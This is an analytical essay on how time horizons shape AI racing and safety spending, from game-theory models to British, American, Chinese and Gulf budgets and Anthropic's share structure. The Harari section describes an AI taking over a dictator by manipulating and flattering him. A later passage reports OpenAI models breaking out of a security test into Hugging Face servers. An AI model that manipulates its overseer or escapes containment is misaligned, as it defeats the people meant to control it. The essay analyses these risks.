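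- danger now, prize later: (1 − p) × (1 + 0.5 × d¹⁰) > 1
- prize now, danger later: 1.5 × (1 − p × d¹⁰) > 1

The table gives the highest risk at which racing is still worthwhile.

| Discount factor | Danger now, prize in ten years | Prize now, danger in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 15% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 31% | 37% |

For leaders who care only about what they receive in office, a discount factor of 0.90 corresponds to about a 9% chance of leaving office in each period, and 0.95 to about a 4% chance.

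Patience leads to racing when the danger comes before the prize, and to caution when the prize comes first. In the first case, at a risk of 20%, an actor with a discount factor of 0.99 races while one with a factor of 0.90 goes slowly. In the second, at a risk of 50%, the impatient actor races and the patient one doesn't. A perfectly patient actor would accept a risk of up to one third in either case, because timing would no longer matter.

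The benefits of AI could come before or after its greatest dangers. A company can sell a powerful model as soon as it is ready, while the danger may grow as later models become more capable. But a government that wants military supremacy may run its greatest risk while developing the system and benefit only years later, once its forces have learned to use it. A long horizon would then make that government more willing to take that risk.

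### Two firms that can race or wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race in which the danger builds up over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to top speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed pace slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but once it is above, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the risk until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous system still exists.

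A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, so both firms gain when they advance together.

The firms can race all the time, or they can follow a strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Under pacing, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it does. They pause if they have overshot it a little, but race if they have overshot it a lot, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait for it.

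An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. Which equilibria exist depends on g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, and on λ, the "effective hazard". λ is the constant yearly risk that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
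- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress at top speed lowers them by 15% a year, and safety advances at half of top speed. The two cutoffs are then 2.5% and 10%.

Patience doesn't affect these cutoffs, but it can affect λ. If the risk climbs by a quarter of a percentage point with each year of racing, λ is about 1.9% for firms with a discount factor of 0.86, so only racing is possible. For firms with a discount factor of 0.94, λ is about 3.6%, and pacing becomes possible too. Patient firms give the danger more weight because it comes late, as in the last column of the first table. If the risk were the same however far the firms overshot, patience would not affect λ.

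Racing remains an equilibrium at 3.6%, though, so patience can make restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Both firms would prefer to pace, but one that slows down alone gives up its lead to a rival that keeps going.

### What the discounting condition requires

Fudenberg and Koh also ask when racing is the only possible outcome, even if firms can reward and punish each other for anything they have done before. They prove that two firms starting level at the threshold will race for ever if both of these hold, where r is the yearly discount rate:

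λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

r + λ > (α² + β²) ÷ (α − β)

The second line, the discounting condition, requires firms to be impatient enough. In the example the right-hand side is 1.25, so the discount rate would have to be about 125% a year. A firm that impatient would value next year's profit at less than 30% of this year's. The requirement is much weaker when rivals do each other little harm. If β were 2% instead of 15%, the right-hand side would be about 0.22, and a leader with a 25% exit hazard who cared only about time in office would be impatient enough.

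Firms that are patient enough can cooperate in a more dangerous way, by taking turns to race. When the risk is constant, lies between the two cutoffs and satisfies r + λ < α, one firm can race past the threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. If either breaks the pattern, both race for ever. Each firm expects to earn more this way than by pacing, although taking turns makes no one safer and pacing would have avoided the risk of disaster altogether. In the example, a discount rate of 6% and a risk of 5% are low enough, since they add up to 11% and α is 20%.

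Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a lead before its rival notices. With a constant risk of 3% and a discount rate of 6%, firms can sustain pacing if the delay between development and release is no more than about 1.8 years. At a discount rate of 10%, the limit is about 0.9 years. Outside evaluators who can inspect unreleased models would shorten the time a lead stays hidden.

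Fudenberg and Koh assume that the discount rate r is greater than α − β, because otherwise the profits from racing together could be infinite. In the example, r must be above 5%, so the model can't describe an actor with Jones's discount factor of 0.99, which implies a rate of about 1%. The model also doesn't let either firm pay to make safety advance faster. Its results therefore apply to accepting delay, which is one form of AI safety spending, but not to spending money or computing power on research.

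### From firms to governments

Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't model governments separately. Their model fits this competition in some ways, since neither government can make the other slow down and each has reason to fear a disaster that would destroy both.

Governments often care about relative power, so a rival's progress may hurt them (β) almost as much as their own progress helps them (α). As β approaches α, the lower cutoff falls towards zero, and even a small risk makes an agreement worthwhile. The upper cutoff doesn't move, so racing remains possible. But military projects are easier to hide than commercial products, which makes any agreement harder to keep.

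The disaster may also be different for a ruler. In the model, it ends both firms' profits. A ruler who could stay in power through a limited loss of control would have less reason to slow down than either firm, however patient he was.

The two firms also share one discount rate, so the model doesn't cover a patient autocrat facing an elected leader with two years left. If the same reasoning holds with different rates, pacing lasts only while both sides prefer it to a race, so it depends on the less patient side. A new leader can also abandon a predecessor's policy, while the firms in the model follow one plan for ever.

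### The old have less time to wait

A race can also offer a ruler the chance of a longer life, as well as supremacy. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without it everyone alive today will die within decades, mostly from disease and ageing.

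His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it then increases expected life if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%.

Usually the choice is also about when to launch, since safety work can reduce the risk during a delay. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

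delay = (1 ÷ s) × ln[p × (m + s) ÷ (m − n)]

- p is the risk of extinction from launching today.
- s is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk.
- m is a person's yearly death rate now, equal to 1 divided by the expected years left.
- n is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The next table applies the formula to people with different amounts of life left, assuming that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. An American man of 73 can expect to live roughly 12.5 more years.

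| Expected years of life left | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 years | 11.2 years | 15.6 years |
| 40 | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 12.5 | none | 1.5 years | 5.9 years |

Older people gain from an earlier launch because they are more likely to die during the delay. They also have fewer years to lose if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom says the same of people who are ill, and thinks that people whose lives are bad now have less to lose from a risky launch.

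More patient people can want to launch superintelligence sooner. When the risk is 20%, a discount rate of 3% raises the best delay for someone with 40 years left from 0.7 to 2.6 years. Most of the potential gain is centuries of life in the distant future, so discounting shrinks it more than the years at risk now. Bostrom finds that the effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would also be much better, because impatient people then don't want to wait for the improvement.

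A selfish ruler in his seventies could therefore be in more of a hurry to develop advanced AI than the people he governs. The earlier evidence that countries grow more slowly under ageing dictators suggested that old rulers neglect the future, but rulers who hoped AI would rejuvenate them would race for it recklessly. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. The conversation is some sign of a hope for longer life, but it was small talk and isn't evidence of their AI policies.

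Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because he expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. A close race makes that pause difficult, and Bostrom says that whoever is ahead leads by only a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

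### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and gives almost no attention to what they want. Many people care about humanity's future as well as their own lifespan. Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. He also says nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent.

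Bostrom says that he is examining one moral perspective and that no particular policy follows from it. Haggstrom sees this as a way of avoiding responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

Another problem is that Bostrom's tests ignore who gets the extra years. He says the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then pass his simplest test, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Almost nobody would accept that trade. His versions in which each extra year is worth less than the one before are more cautious, but they still add up years regardless of who gets them.

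These are strong objections to using the calculation as a guide for society. They are weaker objections to the prediction about a selfish ruler, who can ignore future generations and doesn't need anyone's consent. That prediction fails if he cares about his children or his place in history, or doubts that superintelligence would arrive in time to help him.

The case for racing also weakens if ordinary medicine improves. If new treatments gave the 73-year-old 40 more years instead of 12.5, his best delay at a 50% risk would rise from 1.5 years to 9.4. Specialised medical AI might produce such treatments without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that they would justify a longer wait. Research on ageing could then do more than arguments about extinction to make an old ruler wait.

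### When the danger itself shortens the horizon

Fear of extinction doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that it makes them less patient, because they are less likely to be around to enjoy whatever they put off. Let M be the yearly risk of human extinction and m a person's yearly risk of dying from other causes. With no other reason for impatience, the discount factor is:

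- for a selfish person, (1 − M) × (1 − m)
- for a family that stays the same size and cares equally about all its members, 1 − M

The second factor doesn't include m because children replace the people who die, but nobody replaces anyone after extinction. If M rises from 1% to 5%, the family's weight on a benefit ten years away falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Olson thought an heir could give a king a longer horizon, but having an heir doesn't offset the risk of extinction.

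Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the danger is greater will have less reason to invest in preventing it, unless they believe a particular precaution will work. This exception matters a great deal because preventing extinction also prevents the loss that made everyone impatient.

Whether the paradox holds depends on the kind of danger. If people face the danger only once, as in Jones's model, halving the risk is more valuable when the risk is larger. If the danger returns every year, the value of halving the risk first rises with the size of the risk and then falls. For an actor with a discount factor of 0.99, before accounting for extinction, permanently halving the yearly risk is worth about 4 years of present income if the risk is 0.1%, 17 if it is 1% and 12 if it is 5%. The paradox therefore appears only when the yearly risk is already high, because halving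 it still leaves a future too short to be worth much.

Actors who think they can't affect the risk at all are more worrying. A government convinced that its rivals will build dangerous AI whatever it does may treat extinction as bad luck and take the benefits of racing while it can. In the first table, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the extra risk an actor will accept from 37% to 56% if the prize comes before the danger. If the danger comes first, the same change makes racing less attractive, because an actor who expects an early end values a distant prize less.

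### Dictators and flattering machines

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives autocrats a different reason to fear AI. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says it would be far easier for an AI to take over a dictatorship than a democracy. In a dictatorship, an AI might need to manipulate only one person, while a system that learned to manipulate an American president could still meet resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media.

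Harari's book *Nexus* (2024) compares this danger to the courtiers who isolated past rulers and ran the state in their name. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, he thinks an AI that controlled what a dictator heard could make him its puppet, and he calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". In a passage reposted by Newwz Space, he writes that the easiest way for an AI to gain power would be to win the favour of "some paranoid Tiberius". The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled access to him.

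This argument rests on history and has not been tested, but it fits economists' findings about the bad information that reaches dictators. It applies best to personalist rule, because in an institutionalised autocracy an AI might also have to deceive a party leadership and rival agencies. Democracy's advantage is also limited, because an AI that gained control of a company's computers or a power grid would not need to persuade a president.

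Fear may lead dictators to adopt AI quickly, because they have long had more reason to fear people than AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier about AI's appeal to autocrats. A capable general may stage a coup, so dictators often choose loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. AI might let them watch subordinates without relying on informants, who have interests of their own, or even replace those subordinates.

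Suppose an AI surveillance system would cut the yearly chance that human rivals remove a ruler from 10% to 6%. He gains from adopting it unless the chance that the system itself takes power from him is more than 4% a year. For a secure ruler whose yearly risk from rivals is only 4%, the same proportional cut brings it down to 2.4%, so he should refuse if the yearly risk from the system is above 1.6%. The fear that Harari describes is therefore more likely to slow down a secure ruler than an insecure one. An insecure ruler may rush to depend on a system he doesn't understand because he fears the people around him so much.

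Even the secure ruler has to notice the danger. An AI that told him what he wanted to hear would look like a success.

If he did notice, he would have good reason to fund research into how to tell whether an AI is hiding its aims and how to shut it down. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, an article on *Nexus*, calls this the autocrat's own alignment problem, since a surveillance system powerful enough to crush all resistance could also act against him. Some of that research would protect everyone if he shared it. But he would be paying for an AI that obeys him, and his neighbours and subjects might have as much to fear from that AI as from one that had escaped his control.

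## What have governments with long and short horizons done about AI safety?

A government's budget is better evidence than its statements of what it will give up for AI safety. Britain has one of the clearest budgets for this. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests the most advanced models, puts its funding at £66 million a year. It also has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its researchers study how a system might evade human control, but also how AI could help with cyberattacks or sway people's opinions, so only part of the money goes on preventing loss of control.

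The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at $11.0 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, gives $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. Congress set the $55 million as a minimum but the $10 million as a maximum, according to wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

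The British institute gets about eight times as much money a year as CAISI. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compares £360 million for the British institute with about $10 million for CAISI, but the British figure seems to be a total for several years.

Three other governments have announced sums that allow a rough comparison. In 2024 Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. Singapore's safety institute grew out of a Digital Trust Centre that the government founded in 2022 with S$50 million. The European Union gave its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI, €46.5 million in initial funding. The table spreads Singapore's money over five years and counts the EU's as one year of funding.

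| Body | Yearly funding | Per million of GDP | Share of public AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | 22 | 12% of the £2bn AI action plan |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$10m | 13 | about 5% of a S$1bn AI plan from 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10m | 3 | 2% of a C$2.4bn AI package from 2024 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | 3 | about 5% of roughly €1bn a year |
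| US CAISI | $11m | 0.4 | about 18% of NIST's AI work, and far less of all federal AI money |

Britain spends £22 per £1 million of GDP, or 0.0022%. Jones recommends at least 1%, which would be £10,000 per £1 million, about 450 times as much. Companies, rather than governments, could pay for a large part of that.

The last column depends heavily on what counts as public AI money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of Britain's £2 billion action plan goes to the institute, and Highways Magazine gives the period as 2026-27 to 2029-30. The UK government also plans to put £1.6 billion of research council money into AI over the same four years. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords about another £1.1 billion for AI hardware. If none of these sums overlap, counting all three lowers the institute's share from 12% to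 about 5%.

Time horizons can't explain most of the ranking. British and American leaders both face voters every four or five years, yet Britain spends about 60 times as much on AI safety relative to its economy. A likelier explanation is where the leading AI companies are. If a British minister persuades developers to slow down, American shareholders bear most of the cost. An American president who did the same would face immediate objections from the companies and would have to explain why China was catching up.

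Testing a model costs about the same in large and small countries, so measuring spending as a share of GDP makes small, rich countries look more generous. In absolute terms, CAISI gets more money than Singapore's centre does.

Singapore is the only country in the table whose rulers can reasonably expect decades in power. The same party has governed since 1959, and Millemaci and Monteforte count the country as an autocracy. Its second place fits the theory of the patient ruler. However, Singapore's centre also works on data privacy, and one case isn't enough to separate the effect of secure tenure from those of being small and rich.

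Japan, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing from the table because none of them has a separate, widely reported budget for AI safety. Japan's institute, for instance, is part of a government information technology agency, so its costs are hard to separate from the agency's. Money for the same purpose may also go through universities, ministries or security services, so a country's absence from the table does not mean it spends nothing.

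### China

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about losing control of AI. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that AI might develop goals that people never intended during an "intelligence explosion", and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative (quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

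The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest is about the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and about governments that restrict technology exports.

Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), published separately on the journal's website, proposes remedies including new laws, technical monitoring, early warnings, emergency response and shared tools for spotting risks. It specifies no sum of money, deadline or agency in charge. Because governments distrust each other, the article recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Cooperation on the danger that Qing finds most alarming would therefore probably come late.

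The party might want to talk about loss of control because warnings about runaway AI are a convenient way to criticise a rival. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), an earlier commentary on the same website as the November article, treated the incident as evidence of a real risk, but also as the result of America's market-led policy. Its remedies match those in the November article almost word for word, so they are probably an approved formula and not a new plan.

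The warnings in *Qiushi* could still have practical effects, because officials read the journal partly to learn what they can safely say. A Chinese engineer who thinks a model is hard to control can now cite the party's own journal, unlike Chen Xing, who lost his post after warning about China's dams.

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, came closer to announcing a policy on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. According to ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026), companies will have to manage risks more closely and disclose dangers, incidents and weaknesses in their systems. They will also get transition periods and "sandboxes" in which to try out new products under looser rules. Wang called for countries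 to coordinate when they disclose weaknesses and respond to risks. The article links this plan to models escaping control, but does not attribute that link to Wang.

According to the same article, China and the United States agreed at a summit in September 2026 to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel costs very little but could matter a great deal in an emergency.

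China still had no single national AI law when Wang spoke, although the cabinet had put one on its work plan in 2023, as Caixin reported in *China to Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). A government that doesn't face elections can still take years to agree on a law, particularly when it also wants its AI companies to catch up with American ones.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in early 2025, is a network of universities and research institutes, unlike Britain's single agency. Zeng Yi, who heads a separate institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, discussed superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator in Peng and Zeng (2026), *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence*. In September 2026 the Chinese government issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of principles. Experts discussed the framework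 in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), focusing on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

China also does a lot of work on technical standards. Its market regulator says the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 49 are for particular industries. The other 29 are more general and cover security, trustworthiness, data management and how people interact with computers. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much work goes into keeping control of AI.

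Much of what China calls AI safety is control of content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it for political censorship. A 2024 technical standard for chatbots lists 31 risks, beginning with threats to the state and to "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The standard treats models that deceive people or copy themselves only as longer-term concerns. In *Preventing AI Doomsday?*, Cowhig (2026) links to material on a Chinese collection of ideologically suitable training data, and thinks talk of doomsday distracts from what China's leaders want from AI.

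A ruler has a reason to pay for content control however long he expects to stay in power, because a chatbot that criticises him can harm him immediately. So a large Chinese *anquan* ("safety" or "security") budget would not by itself be evidence of long-term planning. Content control and AI safety work overlap a little. Engineers use similar methods to train a model to refuse a question about a leader and a question about making anthrax, but they can't learn from either whether the model would resist being switched off.

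Figures for China's public funding of AI development are easier to find than figures for safety. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. There is no comparable known figure for research on loss of control, so the recent statements are evidence of concern among senior officials, but not of how much the government will spend.

### The Gulf monarchies

If expecting a long tenure makes rulers spend on AI safety, the effect should be easiest to see in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, is 41 and already runs the government. Of the six Saudi kings before his father, four died naturally in office, one was deposed by his family and one was assassinated. The United Arab Emirates has had three presidents since 1971, and the first two held office until they died. The third, Mohamed bin Zayed, has made his son crown prince of Abu Dhabi,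 so he also has an heir to plan for.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are both investing in AI on a scale that fits a long horizon. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain in 2025. Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, which plans to build nearly 2 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. In Abu Dhabi, a brother of the president chairs MGX, a state-backed investment company that aims to manage $100 billion. The emirate is also building a 5-gigawatt AI campus. These projects prepare for a time when oil brings in less money, and a ruler who expected to lose power next year would have little reason to start them.

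Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates show little sign of a safety programme. Both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The AI company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from Abu Dhabi, signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul the following year. G42 then published a safety framework that concentrates on biological and cyber threats. Saudi Arabia has official AI ethics principles and an AI ethics research centre in Riyadh. None of these measures is a public institute that tests advanced models for loss of control.

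The New York Times names seven countries that have formed institutes similar to the British one, and neither Gulf state is among them. But the list is incomplete, since it leaves out South Korea, which opened an institute in 2024.

Cost can't be the obstacle, because to match Britain's spending as a share of GDP, Saudi Arabia would need only about $26 million a year and the Emirates about $12 million. The Emirati figure is roughly 0.01% of what MGX aims to manage. These sums are so small that either government could already be spending that much without outsiders noticing.

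Free-riding is a better explanation. American companies train most of the models that run in Gulf data centres, and those companies and the British institute already test them. A ruler in Riyadh gets most of the benefit of that work without paying for it. He might also doubt that a small Saudi institute could change how a company in San Francisco trains its models.

But he has other ways to influence these companies. MGX has invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI, and companies that need land, power and capital can't easily ignore the people who supply them. A far-sighted investor could ask for independent safety tests in return. Gulf investors may have done so in private, but they haven't announced any such conditions.

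The Gulf states are therefore weak evidence that secure rulers spend on safety. Their rulers do not look impatient, but they have directed their long-term investment toward owning part of the AI industry. We would predict this from the two-way choice between racing and caution if they expect the largest rewards to come late and think other governments will deal with the danger.

### Washington changes its mind

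In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

The funding record is more mixed. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by about $628 million, to $831.9 million (NIST, 2025). Congress approved $1.85 billion instead, but $663 million of that was for projects that members of Congress had chosen. Without those projects, NIST's budget rose by only about 2%.

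For 2027 the administration again wants a much smaller NIST, but it has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. A president who can't run again is trying to more than double the budget of an institute his predecessor founded. Gates and Szakal describe the purpose as American dominance in AI, along with tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and studies of Chinese models, but they don't mention loss of control.

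Policy on testing changed even more sharply. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. According to Hansard, a member of the House of Lords complained on 16 June that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes.

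That nineteen-day restriction was more severe than anything in Biden's order. It cost the government very little, because Anthropic and its customers bore the loss.

No election came between the repeal in 2025 and the new order in 2026, so a change in the president's horizon can't explain the return to testing. The administration was probably responding to a visible danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and kept it from the public because it might find and exploit weaknesses in the world's computer networks. The New York Times reported that by May the administration was considering rules similar to the British approach. Governments in the earthquake evidence likewise prepared for dangers they had already seen.

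The change doesn't extend to slowing AI down. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The framework is also hard to assess because the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

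Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, and strong legislation became much more likely.

Three proposals were before Congress in early December, none of them yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

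- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards
- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model
- the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow

A law would be much harder to undo than Biden's order, because a later president would need Congress to repeal it. It would also be harder to pass, because Congress would have to approve it, and either Trump would have to sign it or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

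The SAFE AI Act also shows that elected politicians sometimes propose rules that somebody else will have to carry out. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in the second half of 2027, they would take effect in 2029, probably under the next president.

### The British institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, announced the British institute in November 2023 and lost office eight months later. Under his Labour successor, Keir Starmer, the government gave the institute the £240 million and, in February 2025, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the department that contained the institute. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the institute moved to the Office for the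 Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The name change made some people worry that Britain was giving up on safety. The government told the UK Parliament that the new name better described what the team had always done, and that other programmes dealt with freedom of speech and bias. At the same time, it announced a new team on criminal misuse in a press release.

Research on loss of control continued. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute was studying how AI might evade human control and how likely models were to misbehave (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He also described the Alignment Project, a consortium with up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow people's goals. The project is the British spending most clearly aimed at loss of control, although not all of the money comes from taxpayers.

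In October 2026, Burnham's government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years this would cover. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the sum as $161 million. The package also included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes.

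A month later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from Prime Minister Burnham's office, said that the Budget had allocated £500 million to cyber defences, the testing of advanced AI and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's £120 million is about a quarter of that, and the institute spends part of its money on other dangers. Most of the £500 million protects people from criminals and hostile states that use AI, and voters could see the benefit within a year. The week before the announcement, a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

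Burnham made that announcement on the day he told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was relying on a letter from the institute, whose writers said they believed this but were highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a safety compact in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency.

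None of the three prime ministers could count on still being in office when the institute's work proved useful, and two of them had left within three years of its founding. Yet each new government kept it, and its funding grew. Unlike Biden's order or Australia's carbon price, the institute has caused little disagreement between parties. It has also produced results quickly enough for a prime minister to benefit before the next election. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

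The institute may have survived partly because it has never obstructed anyone. It has no power to regulate, and its researchers cannot see how companies train their best models. If it could delay a release, companies would lobby ministers far more. Its work has also depended on each prime minister's support, and Burnham's abolition of the department that housed it shows how quickly a new leader can reorganise such bodies.

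## Do AI companies shielded from shareholders spend more on safety?

Britain's institute can warn ministers about a dangerous model but can't keep it off the market. The company that built the model can withhold it, at its own expense. Managers at some companies have more to fear from outside investors if they do this, so comparing companies might show whether protection from shareholders leads to more spending on AI safety.

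### Who can outvote the investors

Microsoft and Amazon are ordinary listed companies, whose shareholders can replace the board. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are also listed, but their founders' shares carry extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026 and later sold shares to the public.

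OpenAI is still privately held but may not be for long. In June, it seemed likely to publish its own listing documents before Anthropic priced its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes the share sale as the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's. Anthropic (2026) announced that buyers took 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Those shares cost about $93.5 billion in total and gave the buyers almost no power over the company.

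Investors have become used to companies with more than one class of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had this structure, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October, describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits:

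- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of them and uses it to elect a majority of the directors, four out of seven. The trustees must have no financial interest in the company.
- A holding company that belongs to the seven co-founders has the other. It carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the election of the other three directors.

Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% among themselves. Amazon and Google, which are business partners as well as investors, hold shares without votes.

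The founders keep control until the number of them in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. If each founder independently has the 3% yearly chance of leaving that we assumed earlier for a controlling founder, the chance that at least three remain is 98% after ten years and 84% after twenty. The chance that a single founder remains would be 74% after ten years and 54% after twenty. The group therefore has a longer horizon than any of its members, much as a ruling party can have a longer horizon than its leader.

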